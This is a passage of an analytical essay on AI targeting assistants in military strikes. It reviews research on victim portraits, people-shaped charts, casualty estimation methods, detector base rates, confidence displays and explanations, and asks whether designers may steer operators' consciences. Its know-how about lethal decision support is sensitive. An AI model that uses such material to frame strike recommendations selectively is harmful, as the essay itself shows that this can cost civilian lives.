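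Targeting officers rarely deal with numbers that large, but concern may stop growing at much smaller numbers. Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026), in *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, describe an experiment by Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues in which people gave less to two children, Rokia and Moussa, than to Rokia alone. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, also reports that people helped less when the group in need was larger. This may depend on culture, though. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found the preference for a single victim among western Israelis but not among Bedouin participants, whose culture is more collectivist.

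The preference for one victim over several has also failed to replicate. Researchers told 1,835 Americans that $500,000 would pay for a drug to save either one sick child or a group of eight. The participants offered about $3 of an imagined $5 on average, whether the drug would save one child or eight and whether or not they saw names and photographs.

Proportionality requires expected deaths to count for more as they increase, but a commander whose concern levels off after the first few victims could feel little more concern about 15 deaths than about five. Showing the commander a portrait doesn't correct that, and it may draw attention to whichever child the system happens to have a picture of. A targeting assistant has to give the expected number of deaths, because without it nobody can judge whether the harm is excessive. It therefore can't do what some psychologists suggest for charities,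 which is to leave out the scale of a disaster so as not to numb donors.

### Charts shaped like people

Designers have tried to show the people behind a number by drawing data as human figures or marks, in displays called "anthropographics". *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026) describes a common strategy of replacing a bar with a separate symbol for each person. The design studio Pitch Interactive did this in 2013 for drone strikes in Pakistan. It would be easy to do on a targeting screen too, with 12 small figures in place of the "N:12" on the sample target sheet from the first section.

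Experiments with these charts have been disappointing. In 2017, Boy and colleagues tested whether people-shaped charts of human rights data elicit more empathy than standard charts, and found little or no difference. In 2021, Morais and colleagues used a large sample and combined several humanising techniques in one display to maximise the chance of an effect. They asked participants to allocate hypothetical money, and found at most a small advantage over a plain bar chart. Lee-Robbins and Adar call the effect of such designs negligible, while *Seeing Identity in Data* (2025) calls the evidence mixed. A likely reason for the weak results is that identical silhouettes give the viewer no information about the individual people they represent.

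Lee-Robbins and Adar used richer material, showing 460 participants a video of about five and a half minutes on hunger and displacement in Somalia. One version told the stories of individuals and families with photographs, another showed charts and maps, and a third alternated between the two. Participants could then give away any part of a $2 bonus and keep the rest.

| Video | Average donation |
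|---|---|
| Stories and photographs | $1.02 |
| Charts and maps | $0.86 |
| Both, alternating | $0.75 |

Only the difference between the stories and the mixed version was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that stories work better than charts. The researchers had expected the mixed video to fall between the other two. It may have done badly because it switched between people and data several times, and a better-integrated design might do better. Still, in both this experiment and the Rokia one, 20 years apart, adding numbers to a person's story removed most or all of its advantage. The Rokia result may not be reliable, but contrary evidence is hard to find.

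The three groups donated different amounts, but they did not differ significantly overall in any of the five feelings they reported. Average sympathy across the videos was 4.4 out of 5. In the first Rokia experiment, too, donations differed but reported feelings did not. An armed force that asked its officers how much a new display moved them would therefore learn little about whether it had changed their decisions.

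In 2014, artists laid a giant portrait of a child on a field in north-western Pakistan so that drone crews looking down would see a face instead of the usual specks. They called it *Not a Bug Splat*, after what they said was military slang for people killed by drones. The portrait illustrates the idea of showing crews who would be harmed, but it isn't evidence that doing so changes decisions, because nobody is known to have checked whether a crew saw it or held fire. It also didn't show who was actually in the field, which an assistant would have to do and which is harder than displaying a face.

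### Ten seconds to redirect a missile

*Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021) reports the experiment closest to a strike decision. Civilian students and cadets at the US Air Force Academy used a joystick to fly a simulated drone. In the military version, a missile was already heading for five suspected terrorists when the participant received a message that the five were friendly soldiers. The participant had ten seconds to press a button that would divert the missile to a place where it would kill one person. That person was a peer in the first mission, a commander in the second and a member of the participant's family in the third. Another group faced the same choices in a version with firefighters and water missiles.

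Most participants saved the five when the one was a peer. Students in the military version did so less often when the one was a commander, and even less often when the one was a relative. Cadets were clearly less likely to do so only when the one was a relative. Students were much more willing to sacrifice a relative for five firefighters than for five soldiers. One student explained that "firefighters have families at home", but no participant gave that reason for saving soldiers, who also have families.

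So information about who a person is can change a life-and-death decision within ten seconds, even among people in military training. But here it led participants to save one person and let five die. Restoring the moral weight that decision-makers give one person improves a decision only if they still give due weight to everyone else involved.

The study has limits as evidence about displays. All participants learned who the victim was from the same kind of message, so the study can't show whether a photograph would have had more effect than a sentence. The people at risk were the participant's relative and soldiers or firefighters on the participant's own side, never foreign civilians. The relative always came last, when participants may have been tired of the dilemma or used to it.

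Doing nothing also counted as a choice to spare the one person. Participants who redirected the missile took longer when that person was a relative, so some of those who didn't redirect it may have hesitated until time ran out rather than chosen to spare the relative. This matters for real targeting screens, where designers have to decide whether the strike goes ahead or stops when an operator hesitates.

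### Telling instead of showing

Instead of showing portraits, an assistant could recommend what the operator should prioritize. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 62 US military cadets. For three months, the cadets worked through command exercises with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, each cadet answered a question about a hypothetical war.

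The question had five possible answers, ranging from one in which all 6 million soldiers would die and all the civilians would live to one in which all 4 million civilians would die and all the soldiers would live. The three answers in between divided the deaths between the two groups. Cadets chose once without advice, again after written advice to minimise total deaths, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

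After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the group as a whole moved towards sacrificing more civilians. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again. At first, 49% of cadets advised by a robot changed their answers, compared with 48% of those advised by a human. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", but the robot was no less influential overall.

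The advice changed which fact the cadets prioritized without giving them any new facts, since they already had the death tolls. The share who mentioned protecting civilians when explaining their choices rose from 33% after the first advice to 57% after the second. Cadets said they were just following the adviser in no more than 8% of the explanations at either stage.

Tossell and colleagues interpret the second change as a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values. Sixteen of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers returned to exactly their original ones. But everyone received the advice in the same order, so cadets who simply followed the latest advice would have produced much the same pattern. Six cadets who had resisted the first recommendation changed their answers after the second, and nearly a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than at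 the start. Giving half the cadets the advice in reverse order would help separate the two explanations. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

The cadets chose between millions of imaginary deaths under no reported time pressure, which is very different from deciding whether to hit one house. They also weren't shown any victims, so comparing the effect of advice with the effect of showing victims means comparing different studies with different measures. Advice still seems to have more effect. It changed about half the cadets' answers, whereas charts with people-shaped symbols have barely changed donations. Holbrook and colleagues' participants also deferred heavily to a robot that gave random advice, though the advice concerned facts rather than values.

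The strength of advice also makes it risky, because it moved cadets towards killing more civilians about as easily as it moved them back, so whoever writes the recommendation strongly influences the result. The Belgian cadets felt less responsible even with a conservative AI, so a recommendation to spare civilians might change more decisions than a picture would but weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. Tossell and colleagues suggest, but did not test, software that presents the competing considerations together and leaves people to reflect on them.

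### Whose suffering registers

People respond more strongly to some victims than to others, which is a serious objection to showing operators details about individuals. The law gives a civilian man of 30 the same protection from attack as a girl of seven, but charities choose the girl for their posters. News reports count women and children separately among the dead, which can suggest that the men mattered less or were probably fighters. An assistant that displayed faces and biographies could bring those preferences into decisions about whom to bomb.

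The study of 1,835 Americans found some evidence of such preferences outside the military. Names and photographs alone made no difference, but participants offered less to sick children described as Russian than to those described as American. They also reported less distress and responsibility. The differences were small, but the children were equally ill and the participants had no conflict with them, so a population at war with the operator's country would probably be treated worse.

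Blame also affects whether people help. Lee-Robbins and Adar mention research on childhood obesity in which focusing on individuals reduced support for helping, because the public tends to hold people responsible for the problem. Small and colleagues cite an experiment by Linda Skitka's team in which people decided who deserved subsidised AIDS drugs. When participants had to keep something else in mind, both liberals and conservatives gave less help to patients they considered responsible for their illness. Without the distraction, liberals helped patients equally whether or not they considered them responsible. If the same holds for hurried targeting staff, time pressure would most disadvantage a man they half suspect.

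Identifying a person can also increase hostility toward them. In another experiment that Small and colleagues describe, people felt angrier at an identified wrongdoer than at an unidentified one, and punished the identified one more severely. Suppose an assistant shows an analyst Christo's photograph, his job and his habits. An analyst who still doubts the score of seven may be reminded that he is a person with a life of his own, but one who already believes the score may become more hostile to him. The proposal depends on the first reaction. Details about bystanders are less likely to provoke hostility than details about the suspected fighter, which is a reason to treat the two separately on the screen.

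None of this research involved strikes. No experiment seems to have varied the age, sex or nationality of civilian bystanders and then asked trained operators whether to fire. Christen and colleagues came closest, but they found favouritism towards commanders and relatives, not a preference for children over men or for compatriots over foreigners. The objection is plausible, but the size of the effect in targeting is unknown.

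It also wrongly assumes that a screen without details about the people it shows is neutral. Being male already counted against the people loading trucks in the Airwars story and the people Lavender marked. A line saying that the men at a building are bakers who arrive at four every morning might correct that bias.

A reasonable compromise is to show the same kinds of fact about everyone: how many people are there, what they are doing, why the system classifies each as a fighter or not, and whether they can leave. Photographs would be optional or absent. This gives up some emotional force, though the evidence suggests not much, and it spares operators some of the vivid material that can haunt them. It does not guarantee equal treatment, which an auditor would have to test separately. The facts may also be uneven, since an army often knows more about the men it has been following than about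 the families next door.

### From donors to targeting officers

The donation studies apply only weakly to trained operators under time pressure. They make it plausible that details about the people who would be harmed have some effect on operators' decisions, but they don't show how large it would be, and the evidence on blame leaves even its direction uncertain.

A generous donor gives up a dollar or two and harms nobody, but an operator who holds fire may leave soldiers or other civilians in danger. Campo's interviewees felt most strongly about the friendly troops they were protecting, so civilians on a screen would have to compete with those troops for the crew's sympathy.

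Another difference is that the Somalia videos ran for more than five minutes, while one of Abraham's sources spent about 20 seconds on a target. Christen and colleagues did find an effect within ten seconds, but their information was a few words about someone who mattered personally to the participant, and a short sentence about a stranger may have less effect.

Donors also usually see an appeal once, whereas an officer would see families on the screen repeatedly and might stop noticing them within a week. In 2015, a photograph of Alan Kurdi, a Syrian boy who had drowned, aroused concern that years of rising death tolls had not, but the concern faded fairly quickly. None of these experiments followed people through hundreds of similar decisions, so they can't show whether a display still affects decisions after it becomes routine.

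Training and role may matter more than seeing who would be harmed. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes an experiment in which participants imagined themselves as a deployed commander and decided whether to let civilians fleeing shellfire into a military camp. Civilian participants split about evenly, while about 80% of military participants refused. Participants rated concern for the refugees about as highly as consequences and the duties of the role. They thought turning the refugees away was less just but would cause less harm overall. Military participants tended to justify their refusals by citing the deployment's longer-term interests.

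If that pattern extends to strikes, many officers who approve one already see the moral objection and think something else outweighs it. Making the harm more vivid would not give them a new reason to refuse. It would mainly help officers who had overlooked or underestimated the people at risk, and a plain, accurate sentence may help them as much as a portrait. The evidence on whether soldiers decide differently from civilians is mixed, however. Christen and colleagues found few differences between cadets and students, though the cadets were about 20 and may not have absorbed the role yet.

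A small effect could still matter because commanders make so many decisions. As an illustration, if a better display had led them to drop one strike in 200, that would have removed 65 of the 13,000 targets in the first month of the war with Iran. But this research doesn't show that they would have dropped the strikes that should not have happened.

An armed force could test this in an exercise by giving officers the same set of cases and randomly assigning each officer to see the people at risk as a code, as a plain description, or as a description with photographs. Some of the strikes would be clearly unlawful and others clearly lawful, and the officers would work at a realistic pace for several days. A display that improved judgement would increase refusals of the unlawful strikes and have little effect on refusals of the lawful ones. If refusals rose equally for both, the display would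 have made officers more reluctant to strike but no better at telling which strikes to refuse.

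## Do displayed uncertainty and casualty estimates lead to better decisions?

People rely on a machine more sensibly when they know how often it is right. No experiment seems to have tested whether displaying an estimate of civilian deaths also leads to better decisions about strikes. Such an estimate may leave out the most common cause of civilian deaths, and even a correct percentage or average can lead to the wrong decision.

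### How planners estimate civilian harm

The fullest public account of the method is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). In August 2026, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still listed this series of instructions among their training course materials.

Planners have to answer five questions before an attack. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon? Would a different weapon or method spare them and still achieve the attack's aim? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause? And would those casualties be excessive for the military advantage, or does a higher commander need to decide?

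The analysis has up to five levels. At the first, the analyst draws a line around the target, far enough away to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the American arsenal. If nothing civilian is inside the line, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst repeats the exercise for guided weapons, then for a particular weapon, and then for a fuse that makes the bomb explode underground or inside the target. At each level, the danger area shrinks and the restrictions on the attacker increase. At the first three levels, "low" means that a person standing unprotected outside the line has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

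Only the fifth level estimates casualties. The analyst works out the floor area of each building in the danger area, looks up how many people that type of building usually holds per 1,000 square feet by day or night, and applies a casualty factor for the type of weapon. In an invented example, a block of flats has 6,000 square feet of floor, the table gives three people per 1,000 square feet at night, and the factor is one half, so the estimate is nine casualties. The table gives a typical figure, not a count of the residents, but an analyst can replace it with a better one if a unit has been watching the building.

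Assistants such as the Gospel reportedly supply such numbers too, according to RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, from a London defence think tank.

The planners then compare the estimate with a limit, the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value". The president or the defence secretary usually sets it for an operation, and regional commanders can do so if neither has. If the estimate is above the cut-off, the target is classed as "CDE 5 High" and the decision normally goes to a more senior level. Otherwise it is classed as "CDE 5 Low", so with a cut-off of five, an attack that planners expect to cause four civilian casualties is officially "low". The cut-off mainly determines who may approve the strike, and the duty to judge proportionality applies whether or not the estimate is above it.

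The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn planners never to present a fifth-level estimate as a precise "casualty count". They also require analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measures for reducing the harm. In its written guidance, the US military already accepts part of the proposal that operators should see uncertainty.

### What the estimate leaves out

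The standard estimate excludes passersby, such as drivers and pedestrians, unless planners can predict their presence. It assumes that the weapon works and the crew delivers it as planned. It also leaves out secondary explosions, for example when a bomb sets off a weapons store beneath a house. For many guns and rockets fired directly at a target, the US military doesn't require a formal estimate. When time is short, an aircrew or a controller on the ground can make the estimate verbally. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded form of the method that carries more risk.

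Estimates also go out of date. A family can move into an empty house between the analysis and the strike, and the table of typical occupancy will not show it.

The method captures few delayed effects. Planners analyse toxic plumes and floods separately, but the casualty worksheet covers people whom blast, fragments or falling masonry would hurt. If an attack would unavoidably damage a power line that serves civilians, and nothing else civilian is at risk, the result is "CDE 5 Low". The casualty estimate excludes people who later die because a hospital or water pump has lost electricity.

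The most serious omission from these estimates is the risk of misidentifying the target. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs report that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Yet in their 2015 revision, they reworded the first of the five questions to make clear that identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the harm. Dividing the work makes sense because recognising a headquarters and calculating a blast require different skills, but the estimate then assumes that the identification is correct. It mainly counts people near the target and people inside buildings with both military and civilian uses. If a database lists a school as purely military, as at Minab, the estimate may leave out the pupils inside.

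### A detector that is "90% accurate"

The software that now helps with identification can have a high accuracy figure and still be wrong about most of the buildings it flags. Suppose a district has 1,000 buildings, of which 50 are military, and a detector catches 90% of the military buildings but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It flags 45 military buildings and 95 civilian ones, so about two in three of the flagged buildings are civilian.

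The manufacturer can still truthfully call the detector "90% accurate", because it classifies 900 of the 1,000 buildings correctly. But an analyst who sees that label next to a flagged building will probably think the building is 90% likely to be military, when the real figure is 32%. Most of the buildings it flags are civilian because civilian buildings outnumber military ones 19 to 1.

The same software's flags would be more reliable in an area with more military buildings. If 500 of the 1,000 buildings were military, it would flag 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so one flag in ten would be wrong. If only ten were military, 11 flags in 12 would be wrong. An assistant therefore can't display the same accuracy figure everywhere. It needs an estimate of how common military buildings are in the area, and that estimate may be poor.

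The 90% that officers reported for Lavender was a different measure, the share of marked names that a check found correct. By that measure, one marked name in ten was wrong, instead of two in three. An officer with 20 seconds for each target is unlikely to ask which measure a displayed 90% refers to.

Counts are easier to understand than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, found that people solved Bayesian reasoning problems correctly far more often when they saw counts instead. A targeting screen could read, "Of 140 buildings flagged like this one, about 45 were military."

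A second check also helps, but only if its errors are independent of the first's. If another sensor with the same error rates examined the 140 flagged buildings, it would confirm about 40 of the military ones and nine or ten of the civilian ones, so around four in five of the buildings flagged twice would be military. If both checks rely on the same old database label, the second adds nothing.

### An average that hides 20 deaths

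Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of killing no civilians and a 10% chance of killing 20. The average is two deaths (0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20). If the limit is five and the screen shows only the average, the strike passes, even though it will kill either nobody or four times the limit. A commander who approves 100 such strikes should expect about ten of them to kill 20 civilians each.

Risks like this can easily arise, for example, if a hall beside the target is empty on most nights but full of wedding guests on the others.

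The commander also needs to know about the split, because an average of two deaths doesn't show whether it is worth checking who is there before striking. If two people live next to the target and never leave, waiting an hour achieves nothing. But if a group of 20 is either in the hall or not, somebody can look. On nine nights out of ten the hall would be empty, and the strike could go ahead without killing any of them.

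A better screen would show that nobody dies in nine cases out of ten and about 20 people die in the tenth. Besides limiting the average, headquarters could limit the chance of more than five deaths, which is 10% here. Someone would have to make the moral decision of how large a chance is acceptable. The wording matters too, since "90% chance of no civilian deaths" is equally true but sounds much more reassuring.

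The two examples can also combine. Suppose the detector chose the target, nobody has checked it, and any building it flagged wrongly is home to six people whom the strike would kill. The chance of a wrong flag is 68%, which adds about four expected deaths to the two from the hall. The total of about six is above the limit, but an estimate that assumes the identification is correct would still show two. An attack on evidence this weak would break the rule of distinction regardless of how many neighbours it was expected to kill.

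Showing a range doesn't make up for missing data. If planners have only a table of typical occupancy, a "10% chance" that a hall is full would be invented.

### Telling people how reliable the machine is

Research on displays of reliability began with the problem of friendly fire. Armies developed devices that send a signal to a distant figure. If a comrade's transponder replies, the device shows "friend". Otherwise it shows "unknown", and the figure could be an enemy, a civilian or a comrade with a broken transponder.

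In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 participants use a simulated device whose reliability varied, and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately as the reliability changed. Participants who trusted the device more also relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not correlate with how much they relied on it, so knowing how reliable a device is does not fully determine how much people rely on it.

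A single overall reliability figure is also too crude, because "unknown" is a stronger sign of an enemy where there are few friendly soldiers. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested displays that changed with the situation, showing reliability as a pie chart or a mesh pattern, either combined with the identification or separate from it. Their results favoured the combined displays.

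These experiments are old but still some of the most direct evidence that telling soldiers how reliable a machine is changes how they might use it. They provide little evidence about protecting civilians, because civilians carry no transponders and would all show up as "unknown".

More recently, Kahn and colleagues told participants either that an adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested. The West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. The civilians' rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had randomised whether the advice was right, so the advisers described as well tested were no more accurate. The cadets responded sensibly to the description they were given, but they would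 have responded the same way to a false one.

General warnings have a different weakness. They apply equally to every label, so they can't help anyone tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. They may also lead people to ignore the labels completely. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest this may have happened with some of the Australian trainee officers whose decisions to shoot didn't change significantly with correct or incorrect AI labels. The researchers had told the trainees at the start that the labels could be wrong. But the trainees could also see for themselves what the stranger was holding, so the warning may not be the explanation.

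Showing a confidence figure for each recommendation could improve an operator's decisions, but only if the operator knows something the AI doesn't or can find it out. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI. Participants who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when it was more confident, but their final answers did not become more accurate. An analyst with a live camera and an hour to spare can investigate an uncertain recommendation, which isn't possible with only a score and three minutes.

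The evidence on displays of expected harm is weaker still, and the Belgian cadets' risk scale did not improve their choices.

### Did explanations improve judgement or only trust?

An assistant can also show the reasons for a recommendation. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, examined this in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real targeting assistant.

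In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, the law lecturer Yahli Shereshevsky (2026) describes what is evidently the same research, a joint project with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the assistant, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail. According to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, the more detailed version included three pieces of source data for each strike.

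The researchers conclude that the soldiers showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias, and that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. But the main results concern how willing participants were to approve a strike. They are evidence that explanations increased trust in the machine relative to a human officer, but not that participants became better at judging which strikes to approve.

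Whether the extra trust is good depends on how sound the machine's recommendations are. If they are as sound as a human officer's, explanations remove an unjustified prejudice. If two in three are wrong, as with the detector above, the soldiers' reluctance was protecting people, and an explanation that overcame it would get some of those people killed.

A preference for human officers also doesn't rule out automation bias. A soldier could accept too many wrong recommendations from the assistant and even more from a colleague. To test for the bias, researchers would have to give participants some wrong recommendations, along with evidence that they were wrong, and see whether participants noticed the errors.

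Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. One is the setting. Another reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether participants acted differently because researchers were observing them, and contrasted the result with reports of 20-second approvals in Gaza. The result and the reports may be compatible, since a soldier may distrust a machine in an experiment and still follow it in a unit whose commanders have approved its use and want more targets. According to the summary under Schneier's post, participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, feelings unrelated to the quality of the evidence also influence approvals and may limit the effect of an explanation.

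Civilian research also gives reason for caution. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the designs that best counter automation bias encourage people to think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

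This favours a targeting assistant that gives reasons the operator can check, such as the date of an image or the original text of an intercepted message. It should also give the best reason to doubt its recommendation, because the facts supporting a strike may all be true and still leave out one that should have stopped it.

### Using AI to catch what the estimate misses

The research organisation CNA has analysed more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from the past two decades. CNA (2024) sorts the failures that contributed to them into four types: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and failure to explore ways of reducing the harm.

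Better numbers would help with only some of these problems. With an accurate estimate, a commander would know more about the civilian environment, and a display of uncertainty might expose a false assumption. Neither would repair a broken radio link, and an estimate for one bomb doesn't make a planner consider a smaller bomb.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, CNA, 2022) suggests four ways AI could protect civilians that closely fit the gaps in the standard estimate. The first is an alert when civilians move into the area around a target. A crew concentrating on the aiming point may not notice a family walking into the edge of the picture.

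The second is to detect changes since planners made the estimate. Software would compare the images they used with the latest ones and flag differences, such as new tents beside a warehouse.

The third is to catch target mix-ups. A crew may follow a white van into a tunnel and then follow a different white van out the other side. Even if the original identification and the estimate were both correct, the missile would still hit the wrong people. Software that tracks both vehicles could warn the crew that they may have switched vans.

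The fourth is to recognise protected symbols, such as a red cross on a roof, and alert the operator or the chain of command.

All four would give the operator a specific reason to look again, and in many cases a second look could settle the matter. They depend much less on emotional response than a portrait of a victim does, and they don't require software to weigh lives against military advantage.

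Even the detector from the first example would be useful in this role. Suppose civilians have recently arrived near 50 of 1,000 planned strikes. With the same error rates, the software would raise 140 alarms, 45 of them correct. Two in three would still be false, but a false alarm would only lead to a second look, while a false target could lead to a strike that kills a family.

Crews who get two false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss them all. The software would also miss five of the 50 strikes, and crews who had come to depend on it might make an error of omission by assuming that no alarm meant nobody was there. An alarm can supplement a crew's own search, but it becomes dangerous if commanders use it as a reason to shorten that search.

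### When deaths become a budget

Even an accurate estimate could create moral distance by leading officers to treat civilian deaths as a budget. If the limit is five and the estimate is four, an officer may feel that no further judgment is needed. But four deaths may still be legally excessive if the target is a single lookout, and the label "low" makes this easier to forget. Officers in Gaza reportedly used estimates as a budget.

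Neta Crawford makes a broader form of this argument, which Devitt summarises. She thinks the deaths commanders knowingly accept fall into a moral blind spot because the law gives armed forces such wide latitude to cause them. An estimate below the cut-off fits this description well, because the deaths appear in advance on an official form, where they are treated as normal.

A limit also gives planners a reason to adjust the estimate. The American method lets analysts base the calculation on either the nearest civilian building or the weakest one nearby, and choosing the weaker building can produce a higher estimate. The Joint Chiefs tell analysts to choose whichever method reflects the situation most accurately, to be consistent and to record their assumptions. But if an analyst's first estimate is six, the limit is five and a commander is waiting, the analyst has an obvious incentive to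 try the other method.

American doctrine dropped the cut-off value in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch and a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended such limits. She argued that they force the military to discuss, before entering a theatre of war, how many civilian casualties are acceptable there.

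Holewinski and the critics may both be right, because a limit makes the people who set it think about civilian deaths but lets those who apply it stop thinking about them. Abolishing the limit removes the first effect without ensuring that commanders will weigh each case more carefully.

The word "budget" also makes these limits sound stricter than they are, because a limit of five deaths per strike doesn't cap the total. A thousand strikes averaging two civilian deaths each would kill about 2,000 civilians, even if no estimate exceeded the limit. This matters more as assistants find more targets. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all, and that assistants are removing this restraint.

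One of their suggestions is a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use an assistant. The law could presume such a strike illegal if the civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allow it only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. The argument is theoretical, and it is unknown whether armies without these systems would destroy much less. The presumption would be stricter than the American cut-off, which mostly refers decisions to higher command, but it would still apply to one strike at a time.

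A running total of expected deaths would show their scale across a campaign. Senior officers most need to see it because they set the limits and the pace, while an analyst can do little about the total. But a headquarters that had reached only half of an agreed limit might treat the remaining deaths as permitted.

Designers could change the approval screen so that commanders are less likely to treat the casualty estimate as settling the decision. They could drop the word "low" and ask commanders to write down what they expect to gain from the strike before the estimate appears. A commander who had written "one lookout, replaceable within a day" would then have to weigh four estimated deaths against that gain, instead of comparing them with a limit of five.

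## Is it legitimate for a targeting assistant to influence its user's conscience?

Asking commanders to write down a strike's expected gain before they see the casualty estimate is a deliberate attempt to change how they think about killing. That can sound sinister even to people who want fewer civilians to die. An army can defend this influence if it is open and consists of facts relevant to the strike. It is much harder to defend if designers choose material for the feelings it produces, and people disagree about who should choose the material.

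### No screen is neutral

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies shape what people perceive, and therefore what they think they are deciding. An essay on military drones published by E-International Relations repeats his example of the ultrasound scan. A scan that reveals a serious defect turns the fetus into a possible patient and gives the parents a choice they would not otherwise have had, but it doesn't determine what they choose.

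Targeting screens shape choices in a similar way. A yellow box presents a person as a detection, and the label "CDE 5 Low" presents four expected deaths as a minor matter. An unchanged screen therefore also influences the operator's conscience. The essay concludes that engineers should try, in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's words, to "build ethics into the user interface" so that it makes justified killing easier and unjustified killing harder.

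Because no screen is neutral, designers can't stay out of moral questions, but that doesn't show which display they should choose. A supermarket has to put something at eye level, but that doesn't excuse a false price label. Somebody who wanted more strikes could use the same argument to justify putting photographs of dead soldiers next to every target.

Critics could reply that accidental influence differs from intended influence. That is a good reason not to blame the engineer who made the box yellow, who probably just wanted it to stand out against grey video. But once an army learns that a label makes people easier to disregard, keeping the label is also a choice. Good intentions don't guarantee the intended effect either, because users interpret a device in their own way, as officers in Gaza reportedly did when they treated casualty estimates as a budget.

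### Duties that need facts

The laws of war are a firmer basis for the proposal. They oblige attackers to verify targets and weigh expected civilian harm, and nobody can do either without information about the people nearby. Showing officers this information therefore holds them to duties they already have. But those duties concern attention and judgement, so a commander who correctly cancels a strike without feeling anything has complied with the law. The legal argument therefore supports showing an accurate count of residents, but not a portrait of them. By the same argument, the screen should also give equally good information about the military advantage.

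Responsibility also depends on what the operator knows. Devitt writes that poorly informed people don't deserve blame unless they kept themselves from being informed. If a screen leaves out the family next door to a target, the operator may kill them without being to blame. But a commander who asks for a simpler screen to avoid distractions can't plead ignorance afterwards.

More information can also expose operators to unfair blame. Devitt distinguishes negligence, which is failing to consider a probable harm, from recklessness, which is foreseeing the harm and doing nothing. Suppose a line about the family appears for four seconds before the next target comes up. The log will record that the operator saw it, so the operator will look reckless even if four seconds was too short to act on it. The argument from responsibility therefore works only for operators who have time to think and the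 power to refuse.

### True statements that steer

The philosopher George Tsai has argued that giving someone reasons, usually considered the respectful alternative to manipulation, can be a form of paternalism. Devitt applies his idea to language models, which can intrude on a person's own deliberation by offering reasons and evidence. She also considers it disrespectful for a model to lead an operator to the right action with incomplete or oversimplified information. She warns that the easier a tool's output is to process, the more it influences people, whatever the tool's limitations.

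Suppose the army knows that Christo, the suspect in the Airwars story, looks after his elderly mother and bought a large amount of fertiliser last week. Without containing a false sentence, a screen could mention only his mother, which might save him, or only the fertiliser, which might get him killed.

The steering is meant to benefit other people, so "paternalism", which usually means interfering with people for their own good, is not quite the right word for it. Operators who decide whether to kill someone also have no private right to make that decision without interference, and their army already constrains them with orders. These points answer part of the objection to steering, but if designers select the facts to produce a result, they have largely made the decision themselves, while the operator still takes the blame.

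Showing officers only some of the facts is also likely to backfire. Many of the Australian trainee officers who worked with AI labels stopped trusting the labels once they noticed a mistake. An officer who found out that the software had withheld the information about the fertiliser would have good reason to doubt everything it later showed about civilians.

An emotional response can still be legitimate. A commander who is disturbed to learn that four children sleep beside the target has understood something important about the strike. A designer manipulates the commander by including a fact because it is disturbing, when the designer would have left out an equally important fact that wasn't.

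### When hesitation costs lives

An operator who stops to think may let someone else die. Imagine that a rocket crew has parked beside the hall from the previous section, which has a 10% chance of holding 20 people. An immediate strike would kill two civilians on average. Waiting ten minutes for a drone to check the hall gives the crew a 30% chance to fire, and a rocket kills four people on average, so waiting costs about 1.2 lives. That favours checking first. If the crew has a 60% chance of firing, waiting costs 2.4 lives and it is better to strike at once. (The sum leaves out the harder choice that follows if the hall turns out to be full.)

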